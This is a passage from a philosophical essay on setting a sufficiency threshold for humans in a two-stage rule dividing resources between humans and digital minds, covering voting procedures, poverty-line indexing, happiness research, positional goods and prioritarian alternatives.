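We could admit that the boundary is vague and say that a human has too little below 90, has enough above 110, and is a doubtful case in between. Timmer suggests that officials could treat doubtful cases as below the line, place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they are above it, or use their discretion.

Treating every doubtful case as below the line is cautious, but it has the same effect as a sharp line at 110, while treating every doubtful case as above the line has the same effect as a sharp line at 90. In the running example, a line at 110 takes 100 more units than a line at 100, and digital minds lose 5,000 points as a result. Giving people the benefit of the doubt usually seems generous in a human welfare system, but here it leaves less for minds that have no guarantee of their own.

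A more ambitious proposal is to remove the sudden drop by letting the weight of a human's interests fall smoothly from infinity at 90 to one at 110. Somebody would then have to defend three choices instead of one: 90, 110 and the shape of the curve between them. Each probably matters less than the choice of a single sharp line, which is an improvement, but human interests above 90 would no longer have absolute priority.

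### Is this everybody's problem?

Timmer argues that critics single out sufficientarians unfairly. Rawls, for instance, gives basic liberties lexical priority over equal opportunity. Once a person's liberties are secure, she too may go from having absolute priority to having none, and the state may neglect her opportunities in order to protect other people's liberties. Timmer thinks any theory has the same problem if it includes several goods and rules for choosing between them. Only a few theories avoid it, such as a utilitarianism that counts only one kind of welfare, and Timmer finds them unattractive.

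The comparison with Rawls is fair, but the general claim seems too strong. Someone who cares about both liberty and opportunity can give up a little of one for enough of the other, without either ever losing all its importance. A prioritarian can also give extra weight to the worse off without a jump at any particular level. The two-stage rule has a further difficulty because its second stage, total utilitarianism, is already a complete way of comparing options and needs no line. Anyone who accepts it for the remainder needs a reason not to use it from the beginning.

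### Treating the line as a decision

Timmer answers by separating the two halves of Frankfurt's definition of having enough. The first is the amount of money that makes a person content, which is a fact about her that researchers could try to discover. Timmer calls a view based on such facts natural sufficientarianism. The second is what it would be reasonable for her to accept, which depends on what people owe one another. Timmer defends a view based on the second half, which Timmer calls political sufficientarianism.

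Political sufficientarians argue that the best theory of justice has to include some line, because we can't say what people owe each other without one. They don't treat its exact level as a fact to be discovered, so the level may be arbitrary in the sense that a slightly different one would have been just as good. Timmer thinks the level is provisionally settled if citizens choose it by a fair democratic procedure and remain free to challenge it.

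We accept this kind of arbitrariness in many laws. Nobody can prove that a town's speed limit should be 50 kilometres an hour rather than 49, but the town needs a limit, and its council can legitimately pick one. Political sufficientarianism is therefore a good reply to anyone who demands an exact derivation of the number 100. It is less help in defending lexical priority, because an arbitrary number is harder to accept when more depends on it. Timmer leaves open whether the best theory would give people below the line absolute priority or only extra priority.

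Another difference from speed limits is that the drivers who have to obey them can vote for the council, while digital minds may have no vote even though they bear most of the burden of a high level.

### A vote that rewards honesty

Basili and colleagues complain that philosophers have said very little about how to choose a threshold. They mention Crisp's impartial spectator, Nicole Hassoun's advice to imagine the choices of a reasonable, free and caring person, and Timmer's appeal to democratic procedures. They contribute a theorem that simple majority rule is strategy-proof if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked.

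A voter has single-peaked preferences if she has one favourite proposal and never prefers another proposal to one that lies between that proposal and her favourite. If her favourite line is 130, she cannot prefer 80 to 100. A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result she likes better by misstating her favourite.

Suppose five voters think the line should be at 60, 80, 100, 130 and 200. Majority rule selects the median, 100. A proposal to raise it loses because the voters at 60, 80 and 100 oppose it, and a proposal to lower it loses because the voters at 100, 130 and 200 oppose it. The table compares this with averaging the five proposals, and shows what happens when one voter at a time is dishonest.

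| What voters report | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 100 | 114 |
| The voter at 200 reports 630 | 100 | 200 |
| The voter at 60 reports 0 | 100 | 102 |
| The voter at 130 reports 90 | 90 | 106 |

Averaging rewards exaggeration. The voter who wants 200 can get exactly that by asking for 630. Under the median rule, the same exaggeration doesn't change the result because her vote was already above the median. A voter can move the median only by voting on the other side of it, as in the last row, and this always moves the result away from what she wants.

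The theorem also covers lines with several dimensions, such as the sets of alternative combinations described earlier. A combination of capability levels counts as enough if it is enough under most voters' proposals. Suppose health and education each have levels from 1 to 3, and there are three voters. Ann thinks level 3 in health is enough, whatever a person's education. Ben thinks a person needs at least level 2 in both. Cara thinks level 3 in education is enough, whatever a person's health. Ann and Ben both accept level 3 in health with level 2 in education, and Ben and Cara both accept level 2 in health with level 3 in education. But only Ben accepts level 2 in both, and only Ann accepts level 3 in health with level 1 in education. The majority therefore requires level 3 in one dimension and at least level 2 in the other, although none of the three voters proposed this.

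It is easy to see why honesty pays here if each voter wants to disagree with the final verdict on as few combinations as possible. By misreporting her view of a combination, she can only make the majority more likely to reach the verdict she thinks wrong. (Basili and colleagues describe the distance between two proposals as the smallest distance between any of their thresholds. Taken literally, this would put two different proposals at no distance from each other whenever they had one threshold in common, so counting disagreements is a safer way to understand closeness.)

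Majority rule in this setting also treats all voters alike and adopts any proposal they all make. If the number of voters is even, Basili and colleagues suggest giving two votes to a randomly chosen president. They also suggest that a randomly selected committee could vote on behalf of everyone, and that voters could use the same method to set a separate poverty line.

Single-peaked preferences are a stronger assumption than they may seem. Suppose a voter's first choice is a line of 200, because she could then retire on the guarantee. She prefers 50 to 100, because at 100 she would pay higher taxes for a guarantee still too low to retire on. The other two voters want 50 and 100. If she truthfully reports 200, the median is 100, but she can get 50, which she prefers, by falsely reporting 50.

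### Who gets a vote

A strategy-proof voting rule gives voters no reason to misreport the level they prefer, but it does not stop them from preferring a selfish one. In the model of Basili and colleagues, the voters are some or all of the people whose lives are judged against the threshold. Under the two-stage rule, only human lives are judged against it, while digital minds bear the burden of meeting it.

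Suppose every voter in the running example wants as much as possible for their own kind. With 1,000 units available, a line at 190 uses all of them, so each human votes for 190 or more. Each digital mind votes for zero. If there are ten humans and nine digital minds, the median voter is human and digital minds get nothing. If one digital mind then makes two copies of itself, digital minds have eleven votes to the humans' ten. The line falls to zero, and under a total utilitarian second stage humans get nothing. Real voters would be less selfish, but a procedure whose result can be overturned by making two copies is a poor way to set a lasting guarantee.

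Giving only humans a vote avoids the problem of copying but creates an obvious bias, because human voters could sincerely persuade themselves that a good enough life includes a second home. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a compromise, which is to limit the votes of mass-produced copies, though whoever sets the limit would largely determine the result.

Another option is to require separate majorities of humans and digital minds for any change. If most humans want the line at 130, most digital minds want it at 90, and it is now at 100, neither group can move it. The line is then stable, but its level depends on where it was when the rule took effect. People would need some other way to choose the starting point, ideally before they knew how much they stood to gain from it.

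### Choosing a floor without knowing your place

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) look for a way to make real people reason impartially. They quote the Roman writer Publius Syrus, who said that no one should be judge in his own case. Philosophers have often tried to meet this demand by imagining people who choose rules for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls called this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance.

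Philosophers who use this device disagree about what such people would choose. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the group's total utility. Rawls thought they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think one person reasoning alone can't predict the outcome of a discussion between people with different values and experiences, so they propose having people hold that discussion in a laboratory.

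Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, asked groups to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income under conditions resembling Rawls's. Each group had five undergraduates, according to Angry Bear's *Rawls Part III* (2003), a blog post about this research. The groups could reach agreement, as Rawls expected, but not on the principle he predicted. They overwhelmingly favoured maximising average income subject to a floor, a minimum income that nobody may fall below.

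Three imaginary societies show how the principles differ. In the first, the lowest income is $15,000 and the average is $30,000. In the second, the figures are $12,000 and $36,000, and in the third, $5,000 and $40,000. Rawls's principle selects the first society, and maximising the average selects the third. Maximising the average with a floor of $10,000 selects the second, because it has the higher average of the two societies that meet the floor. A floor of $14,000 would change the choice to the first society, and a floor of $4,000 would change it to the third. People who agree on the floor principle can therefore still disagree about which society to choose if they set the floor at different levels.

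With a fixed population, maximising the average is the same as maximising the total, so the groups' favourite principle has the same structure as the two-stage rule with a total utilitarian second stage, but applied to income instead of welfare. This is some evidence that ordinary people find it reasonable to divide things among themselves by first guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total.

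Other researchers have repeated and varied the experiments. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa replicated the early ones in Poland. Later work has also given Rawls's difference principle little support. Only 9 percent of subjects in an experiment by Traub and colleagues (2005), and 13.7 percent in one by Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), behaved as the principle requires.

A larger experiment, *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, recorded the floors that groups chose. Its 470 participants, aged 18 to 78, met in 94 groups of five at two sites in the United States. When participants ranked four principles, a floor ranked high, at 1.59 on average. Maximising the lowest income came first for 11 percent, and no taxes or redistribution came first for 16 percent. Each group also settled on a dollar amount for a minimum standard of living. The average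 was $27,074, but the amounts ranged from zero to $50,000, with a standard deviation of $8,287.

The researchers varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Among mixed groups deciding by majority, those in which most members were women set the floor about $3,600 higher. Under unanimity the difference was only $87. Groups with a liberal majority set almost the same floor as other groups under majority rule, but set it about $8,300 higher under unanimity. These estimates come from only 31 groups under majority rule and 33 under unanimity. The estimate for women under majority rule would narrowly miss the usual standard of significance in a two-sided test, while the result for liberals is somewhat firmer.

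These differences make it harder to hold that a fair procedure settles the level. Majority rule, unanimity and random selection of a group's members all seem fair, but the floor may depend on which rule the group uses and who is chosen. Timmer can reply that each result is provisional, but that is easier to accept for a floor that legislators can revise next year than for one that has absolute priority over everything digital minds need.

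All these participants were dividing income among humans, and the floor protected everybody. A selfish person behind the veil has reason to want such a floor, because she might need it. None of the experiments asked participants to divide resources between humans and AI systems, or to support a floor that might leave the participants themselves out.

If we extended the veil to cover digital minds, the same wish to avoid the worst position would favor equal levels over a guarantee for humans. In the earlier case with ten humans and 4,950 digital minds, a person behind the veil has a 99.8 percent chance of turning out to be a digital mind. She would then live at about 9 under the two-stage rule, compared with 10 if the state kept everyone at the same level. A defender of the guarantee might reply that only minds we know to be conscious belong behind the veil, but then we can't use the thought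 experiment to work out who deserves a floor, because we have to decide that before it begins.

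## Adjusting the threshold to growth and rising expectations

A fair vote might set the line for a good enough life at 100 points this year, but the guarantee could have to last for centuries in an economy that digital minds make many times larger. Even if the line stays at 100 points, the number of units needed to reach it changes when medicine gets cheaper or land gets more expensive. The line itself could also need adjusting, because people may come to think that 100 points is no longer enough. Economists who measure poverty have dealt with both problems for decades, using absolute, relative and mixed poverty lines.

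### How poverty lines move

An absolute line represents the same purchasing power for everyone, however much other people have. The best known is the World Bank's international poverty line of $3.00 per person per day, in 2021 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living between countries (World Bank, *Measuring Poverty*). According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live below it.

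According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), Bank staff set the number by converting the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into comparable dollars and taking the median. That was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which they rounded to $3.00.

The previous line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates that inflation alone would have raised it only to $2.38, so the supposedly fixed line rose by about a quarter in real terms. About 540 million people lived on less than $2.38 a day in 2024, and 817 million on less than $3.00. The World Bank denies that the increase reflects rising ambitions, and attributes it to several poor countries, mostly in West Africa, that had started to measure household consumption better and raised their own lines to match. But it accepts that increases in its lines for middle-income countries,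 now $4.20 and $8.30 a day, partly reflect rising standards of what it means to be poor.

A relative poverty line moves with other people's incomes. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60 percent of their country's median income. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses 50 percent. The US National Academy of Social Insurance (NASI) quotes the OECD's reason: avoiding poverty means having access to the goods and services that are customary in one's country. If everybody's income doubles, a relative line doubles too, and the same people are below it.

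In 2018 the World Bank introduced a mixed measure, the societal poverty line. The World Bank gives this formula, in 2017 prices and with the old international line as its minimum:

societal poverty line = max($2.15, $1.15 + 0.5 × median)

The line stays at $2.15 a day in countries where median daily income or consumption is $2 or less. Above that, each extra dollar in the median adds 50 cents to the line. A country with a median of $10 has a line of $6.15, and one with a median of $40 has a line of $21.15.

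### Indexing the guarantee

Indexing the threshold means tying it to a quantity that changes over time. In the running example, ten humans each need 10 units to reach 100 points, and there are 1,000 units in all. The second stage is total utilitarian, so it leaves every human exactly at the threshold.

If the threshold is fixed, the guarantee always takes 100 units. When resources grow tenfold, to 10,000 units, the human share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the amount left for digital minds rises from 900 units to 9,900. No human is worse off, but humans control a much smaller part of the economy.

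A line set at 60 percent of the human median would shrink toward zero. In Europe today most people live above the poverty line, so bringing the poor up to it doesn't change the median. Under the two-stage rule, however, all humans are at the line, so the line determines the median. If humans have 10 units each this year, next year's line is 6 units. Everyone then gets 6, so the following year's line is 3.6, and the one after that is 2.16. After t adjustments the line is 10 × 0.6ᵗ, which is about 0.06 units after ten adjustments, or less than one point of welfare. This happens even if total resources are growing quickly, and even though no human is below the line at any step.

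Raising the percentage to any level below 100 only delays the collapse. At 90 percent of the median, the line falls below one unit after 22 adjustments, and at any percentage above 100 it rises forever.

An absolute floor keeps the line from falling indefinitely. With a floor of 5 units, the line goes from 10 to 6 to 5 and stays there, so the relative part of the formula has no lasting effect. Under the World Bank's mixed formula, the line would settle 15 cents above the formula's minimum. Suppose a country with a median of $10 a day brought everyone exactly to the societal line, recalculated it, and kept repeating the process. The line would go from $6.15 to $4.23 to $3.26 and approach $2.30, because $2.30 is the only amount equal to $1.15 plus half of itself.

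We could avoid the problem by using the median from some past year, but that would be an absolute line. A relative line would also work if most humans had private incomes above the guarantee, but the rule as stated divides everything, so it leaves no such incomes.

A threshold based on the median of all minds also depends on the digital population. The table shows where the next threshold would be if humans start with 10 units each and digital minds share the other 900 evenly.

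| Digital minds | Units for each digital mind | Next line, at 60% of median resources | Next line, at 60% of median welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 6 units | 300 points |
| 450 | 2 | 1.2 units | 60 points |
| 4,950 | 0.18 | 0.11 units | 5 points |

A threshold measured in resources falls as digital minds that need few resources multiply. With 450 of them, the median mind has only 2 units but lives at 100 points, as well as any human. The index counts minds as poor when they simply need little, and a human given 1.2 units would live at 12 points.

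Measuring the median in welfare corrects that mistake but introduces another. With 90 digital minds at 500 points each, the line for humans would be 300 points. Bringing ten humans to that line would take 2,100 units, more than twice what exists. With 4,950 digital minds, the line would fall to 5. Humans could go from having a claim on everything to having a claim on almost nothing, even though their needs had not changed.

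Tying the threshold to total output guarantees humans a fixed share of that output, so the guarantee grows in a boom and shrinks in a recession, regardless of what humans need. Tying it to output per mind would lower it every time a mind was copied.

None of these statistics measures what a good enough life requires. A fixed line comes closest, but only if 100 points remains the right level and 10 units are still enough to reach it.

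### Does growth make people feel better off?

Humans might grow dissatisfied with a fixed guarantee even if it kept providing everything it did at first. The economist Richard Easterlin raised this possibility in "Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?" (1974). He found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that Americans as a whole became no happier between 1946 and 1970, while average income rose substantially. One explanation for this finding, known as the Easterlin paradox, is that people judge their incomes against other people's, so growth raises the standard they judge by as well as their incomes.

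Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the finding in 2008. They compared many more countries and found that people in richer ones were more satisfied with their lives. Each doubling of income went with a similar gain in satisfaction, and they found no income level at which the relationship stopped. Satisfaction also tended to rise as countries grew, although the United States was an exception. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2020 that critics had confused short-run changes with long-run trends. They agreed that happiness and income move together through booms and recessions, but found no significant relationship over the long run.

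A newer objection is that people may change how they use the scale. Someone who answered 7 out of 10 in 1955 may have meant something different from someone who answered 7 in 2005. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, in "Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?" (2025), corrected for this by combining Americans' ratings of their current lives with their ratings of their past lives. In the corrected data, American well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. This result isn't conclusive, because the correction depends on people remembering their earlier lives fairly accurately, but it shows why flat reported happiness is weak evidence that growth achieved nothing.

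Researchers also dispute whether more money eventually stops helping. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010, from more than 450,000 survey responses, that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth used an app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and found no such plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off at around $100,000 only for the least happy fifth or so of people, and kept rising with income for the rest.

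So there may be no income at which most people have nothing more to gain emotionally. But these studies compare different people, so they can't show what happens when everybody becomes richer. A low income also doesn't always mean low satisfaction. Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 small communities around the world, many of which used little money, and found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10, similar to that of rich countries.

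Experiments give better evidence about habituation, or how people get used to what they have. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga studied a charity that gave simple prefabricated houses to randomly chosen families in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The houses made people considerably more satisfied with their lives, but about 60 percent of the gain had disappeared eight months later. In a larger American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50. Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but that the improvement had faded by the second. Because the recipients knew the money would stop, the experiment is an imperfect test of a permanent guarantee.

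Winning a lottery makes people permanently richer, at least if they don't waste the money. A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 other people, but samples that small can easily miss a real effect. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that large prizes had raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. People seem to get used to some of what money brings and keep benefiting from the rest.

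Researchers can also isolate the effect of comparison with others. In 2001 Norwegian newspapers made everyone's tax records easy to search online. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then widened by 29 percent, although publishing the records gave nobody any money. David Card and colleagues told randomly chosen employees of the University of California about a website listing their coworkers' salaries. Those paid less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, while those paid more became no more satisfied.

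On this evidence, growth probably makes people's lives better by their own judgment, but they lose part of the gain by getting used to what they have and comparing themselves with others. If having enough meant feeling satisfied, the resources each person needed would tend to rise as society became richer, though perhaps not in proportion.

### New necessities, comparison and habit

A guarantee can come to seem inadequate because society now requires new goods, because other people have more, or because people are used to what they have. A survey of dissatisfied citizens might not distinguish these reasons, but only the need for new goods gives people a straightforward claim to a higher guarantee.

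Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that a linen shirt is not strictly a necessity of life, since the Greeks and Romans lived very comfortably without linen. But in his time, he added, a respectable day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without one. Amartya Sen later argued that the capability to appear in public without shame is absolute, while the goods a person needs for it depend on the society.

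The India Forum (2025) describes European Commission research which found that the cost of a comparable standard of living differs widely between EU countries, even after the usual adjustment for prices. A single line of $21.82 a day for all of them would therefore be too low in some countries and too high in others.

Suppose digital administrators take over every public office and deal only with people who own a device that takes 3 units to provide. A human without one can't see a doctor or register a child at school. Each human now needs 13 units instead of 10 to reach 100 points, so the guarantee rises from 100 units to 130. The larger guarantee is still a claim to the same standard of life.

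It is a claim to take part, which doesn't have to mean owning the device. If the public offices could use 5 units in all to keep a counter open for people without the device, that would meet the claim and leave 25 more units for digital minds. Officials should look for such alternatives, because guarantees can themselves create necessities. If every household is guaranteed a car, for example, shops may move out of town, and then nobody can manage without one.

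Comparison is harder to assess. The sociologist W. G. Runciman gave relative deprivation its standard definition in 1966. A person is relatively deprived of something if he lacks it, sees others as having it, wants it, and thinks he could feasibly have it. Runciman counted the person's own past or expected future self among the "others", so someone who used to be richer can be relatively deprived too.

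Some relative deprivation lowers a person's standing, as in Axelsen and Nielsen's example of aristocrats who have two votes each. Great wealth can have the same effect even when votes are equal, if the rich can use it to buy newspapers, lawyers or legislators. People with less standing then have a claim to a remedy, and the obvious one is to limit what wealth can buy. Raising the incomes of the poor helps only if it restores their influence.

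Envy alone should not raise the guarantee. Suppose that seeing how digital minds live lowers each human's welfare from 100 to 95 points, and nothing else changes. If the guarantee is set at 100 points of welfare, each human is now 5 points short. Humans gain only 1 point per unit beyond the tenth, so closing the gap takes 5 more units each, or 50 in total. Those 50 units would have given digital minds 2,500 points. Unhappiness from envy is as real as unhappiness from a toothache, and the second stage should count it. But giving it absolute priority would take resources from digital minds because of how humans feel about them, and people who resented digital minds more would receive more. This is a further reason to define the guarantee by needs and capabilities instead of welfare.

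People getting used to what they have is the weakest reason to raise the threshold. The families in the housing experiment got used to their new houses, but the houses still kept out the rain. An even better house would probably also have pleased them for only a few months. If people always needed 5 percent more each year to feel satisfied, no fixed standard of living would be enough.

Sufficientarians who worry about adaptive preferences hold that a woman who has got used to poverty still has a claim to escape it. To be consistent, they should also hold that getting used to good conditions doesn't create a claim to them.

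Being used to something does justify some protection against losing it. A family that has planned its life around a guaranteed house has a complaint if the state takes the house away, because the family had good reason to rely on it. If the guarantee has to fall, this is a reason to warn people early and lower it slowly, but it isn't a reason to raise the guarantee.

Digital minds may not get used to gains the way humans do. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure humans get from repeated rewards, and that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds. Resources that please a human for eight months might then please a digital mind indefinitely. Giving humans ever more to keep them satisfied would then take resources from digital minds that would have benefited for longer.

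### Whether digital minds belong to the comparison group

How far comparison raises a satisfaction-based line depends on whom humans compare themselves with. Suppose a human needs

y = 10 × (r/10)ᶜ

units to feel satisfied, where r is the number of units that people in the comparison group have. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the human's needs follow theirs. At c = 0, comparison has no effect and 10 units are always enough.

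If the comparison group is digital minds who come to have 100 units each, and c is 0.5, a human needs about 32 units. At c = 1, the human needs all 100, and the line is again proportional to somebody else's wealth. But if humans compare themselves only with one another, and all have the same guarantee, then r equals y, and the only positive solution for any c below 1 is 10 units. Growth among digital minds then has no effect on the line. (At c = 1 every equal amount would satisfy humans equally, even one too small to live on, so satisfaction couldn't be the only standard.)

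Nobody knows which case is more realistic. The university employees reacted to the salaries of colleagues, which suggests that people compare themselves most with those they see as similar. Runciman's condition of feasibility also suggests that similarity matters. Few humans would think it feasible to live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, so a digital mind that did so might provoke little or no envy. A digital colleague with the same job, a similar personality and a much larger income might provoke more.

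For the purpose of claims, whether digital minds belong in the comparison group depends on why the comparison is being made. They belong when officials work out what humans need in order to participate, because wealthy digital minds can bid up the price of land and energy, or change how offices and courts operate. They also belong when the concern is power, but not when the only complaint is that they have more than humans do.

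In the earlier table, when there are 4,950 digital minds, the rule leaves each of them at about 9 points and the humans at 100. If comparison with others gives humans claims, it gives these digital minds much stronger ones, but they could press them only at the second stage.

### Goods valued for rank

Some goods can't be guaranteed to everyone, however rich the world becomes. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). They are valuable partly because others have less of them, as with a top job or a place at the most selective university. Shulman and Bostrom similarly describe pleasure drawn from relative status or power over others as "structurally scarce".

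When answering questionnaires, people are willing to give up a lot for rank. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Far fewer chose a shorter holiday that was still longer than other people's, so people don't value everything for the rank it gives them.

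If a good enough life required an income above the human median, at most five of the ten humans could have one, however large the total. Human shortfall could therefore never reach zero. Under a headcount, the first stage would end once five people were above the median, and the other five would always count as lacking enough.

The result is worse if the guarantee covers humans' rank above digital minds. Suppose humans can have a welfare level of 100 only if no digital mind is richer than they are, and otherwise stay at 95 however much they receive. Under the first stage, leaving 900 units unused is then better than giving them to digital minds who would become richer than humans. Total welfare would be 1,000 points instead of almost 46,000. The rule would allow the units to be spread over digital minds if there were enough of them to keep each one poorer than any human, but it would still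 forbid any digital mind from becoming richer than humans. A guarantee with lexical priority must therefore exclude goods valued for rank over others, or the rule will favour waste whenever waste protects human status.

Some goods are scarce but not valued for rank, and these need different treatment. Only so many people can live beside a particular lake. If every human receives enough money to bid for a house there, the price rises and just as many people are disappointed. The state could instead guarantee access to the shore or allocate the houses by lottery. Human societies can also make rank less important by having many kinds of it, so that someone with an ordinary job may be the best chess player in town. This lets more people be respected for something, though it doesn't give everyone a high rank.

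### A line that never rises and a line that never stops

A threshold frozen at today's standard would leave out goods that nobody has invented yet. A list made in 1820 of everything a good life requires would have left out antibiotics and anaesthetics, and a guarantee based on it would now let people die of infections that a week of pills can cure. If future medicine can prevent dementia, a guarantee based on today's care could leave humans with dementia while digital minds had vast wealth, and the second stage would rarely help those humans.

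Most of the respectable arguments for keeping a low poverty line depend on scarcity. Minfin's *Світовий банк пояснив, чому рівень крайньої бідності $3 досі необхідний* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how World Bank economists defended the $3 line against proposals to replace or supplement it with lines ten or fifteen times higher. A line of $30 a day would shift attention to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, where many people live just below that amount. Development aid has fallen by about 30 percent in two years. Even if all development aid went to effective cash payments, it would cover only a third of the cost of ending extreme poverty.

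Lant Pritchett and Martina Viarengo argue that a very low line lets governments appear to have largely solved poverty while many of their citizens are still far from secure. They propose an additional line of $21.50 a day, around the point where further consumption begins to matter much less. Our World in Data takes a middle position, supporting a higher acceptable minimum as the world gets richer, so long as people don't forget the poorest.

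Applied to the two-stage rule, the economists' argument is strong when there are 80 units and some humans are far below the line. It weakens once there are 10,000 units and every human has reached the line, because a higher human standard then competes with the needs of digital minds rather than those of the poorest humans. Nobody considers digital minds when setting poverty lines today.

The opposite mistake is to let the line follow expectations without limit. If the guarantee takes a share s₀ of resources at the start, and grows at a rate h while total resources grow at a rate g, then after t years its share is

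sₜ = s₀ × ((1 + h)/(1 + g))ᵗ

If resources don't grow, a guarantee that starts at 10 percent of them and rises by 5 percent a year takes everything after about 47 years. If resources grow by 3 percent a year, it takes everything after about 120 years. A digital economy might grow fast enough to prevent this, but the rule should not depend on that, because growth could stop for lack of energy or land while expectations kept rising.

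Raising the threshold only for new necessities removes much of the danger. For example, a review every ten years could raise the guarantee when humans need a new good to participate in society or avoid serious harm, and reduce its budget when technology makes an old good cheaper. The review would not raise the guarantee because people envied others or had become used to having more. The human share would then usually fall as the world grew richer, though more slowly than under a fixed threshold.

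But real needs can also use up all the resources. Suppose preventing dementia takes 90 units per human. For ten humans that is 900 units, which is all that digital minds would otherwise receive from a total of 1,000. If a society capped the guarantee at its original 10 percent, the treatment would have to wait until resources reached 10,000 units. The guarantee would then no longer have lexical priority over digital minds, unless people were prepared to say that a life ending in preventable dementia was good enough. Crisp's view that eighty years of high-quality life is enough would exclude treatments that only add years beyond eighty, but not one that saved a person of sixty.

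## Humans just above the line

A human who reaches the line loses her absolute priority and competes with digital minds on equal terms. If the second stage is total utilitarian and digital minds gain more from each unit of resources, the remaining resources always go to them, and she never gets more than the guaranteed minimum.

### How the floor becomes a ceiling

Suppose Ruth, one of the ten humans in the running example, holds 30 units, 20 more than she needs to reach the line, which puts her at 120 points. If the state moves those 20 units to digital minds, she loses 1 point for each unit and they gain 50, so she loses 20 points in total and they gain 1,000. Human shortfall is zero before and after the transfer, so the first stage gives no reason against it. The second stage favours the transfer because it produces a net gain of 980 points.

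The same argument applies to any human above the line. Let x* be the number of units of resources that brings a human to the line, h(x) the welfare she gains from one more unit when she already has x, and D the welfare that digital minds gain from one more unit. If D is greater than h(x) for every x at or above x*, moving everything she has beyond x* to digital minds raises total welfare and still leaves her at the line. The best division therefore gives no human more than x*. If there is enough for everyone, the first stage guarantees each human at least x*, so every human ends up with exactly x*.

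This argument doesn't depend on total resources, so growth from 1,000 units to a million makes no human better off. Copying is important because it keeps D high. If the number of digital minds were fixed and each gained less and less from additional units, D would eventually fall below 1 point per unit, and humans would start to receive more.

The rule would even count against gifts. If a digital friend gave Ruth one unit, she would gain 1 point and the friend would lose 50, so the gift would be an improvement only if the giving itself were worth more than 49 points to the two of them combined. Paid work is a more useful exception. Suppose Ruth will produce 5 units, but only if she can keep one. Letting her keep it gives digital minds 4 units, or 200 points, that would not otherwise exist. Humans can therefore rise above the line as long as somebody needs their work, but that need may not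 last long.

A similar result can arise in a society without digital minds. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that rare diseases and accidents will always keep some people below the line, and that more spending could always help some of them. Lowering the speed limit by one mile an hour slightly inconveniences well-off drivers and saves a few people from serious injury. Anyone who gives small benefits above the line no weight against large ones below it has to lower the limit, and keep lowering it until the roads are completely safe, cars have disappeared, or the economic damage pushes more people below the line than the slower traffic saves.

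In Widerquist's argument, the surplus goes to humans below the line, so his argument applies until the first stage is complete. The argument from digital minds applies after that. Together, the two arguments leave humans above the line with no surplus at either stage.

### A prioritarian second stage

A prioritarian second stage should help humans at 100 if digital minds live much better than that. Suppose an extra point for a mind at level w has a moral weight of 1/wᵃ, where a measures how strong the priority is. At a = 0 this is total utilitarianism. At a = 1, a point counts ten times as much for someone at 100 as for someone at 1,000, and at a = 2 it counts a hundred times as much. As a rises further, the view approaches absolute priority for whoever is worst off.

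A unit gives a human above the line 1 point and a digital mind 50, so the human gets the unit only if her points weigh more than 50 times as much as the digital mind's. At a = 1, a human at 100 points receives more only once digital minds are above 5,000. At a = 2, the threshold is about 707.

Suppose first that the number of digital minds is fixed and that each gains 50 points from every unit it receives, perhaps by running faster. The table shows how well each human lives when there are 1,000 units in all.

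| Digital minds | Total utilitarian | Prioritarian, a = 1 | Prioritarian, a = 2 | Always helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 127 | 177 | 188 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 111 | 173 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 136 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Humans keep a surplus only while there are fewer than 450/50^(1/a) digital minds, which means fewer than 9 at a = 1 and fewer than 64 at a = 2. Even a second stage that always helps the worst off leaves humans at the line once there are 450 digital minds.

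If digital minds can copy themselves freely, they can move society to lower rows of the table. Seven doublings turn 5 digital minds into 640, and humans then have no surplus in any column. A prioritarian may think creating the copies was no improvement, but their interests count once they exist.

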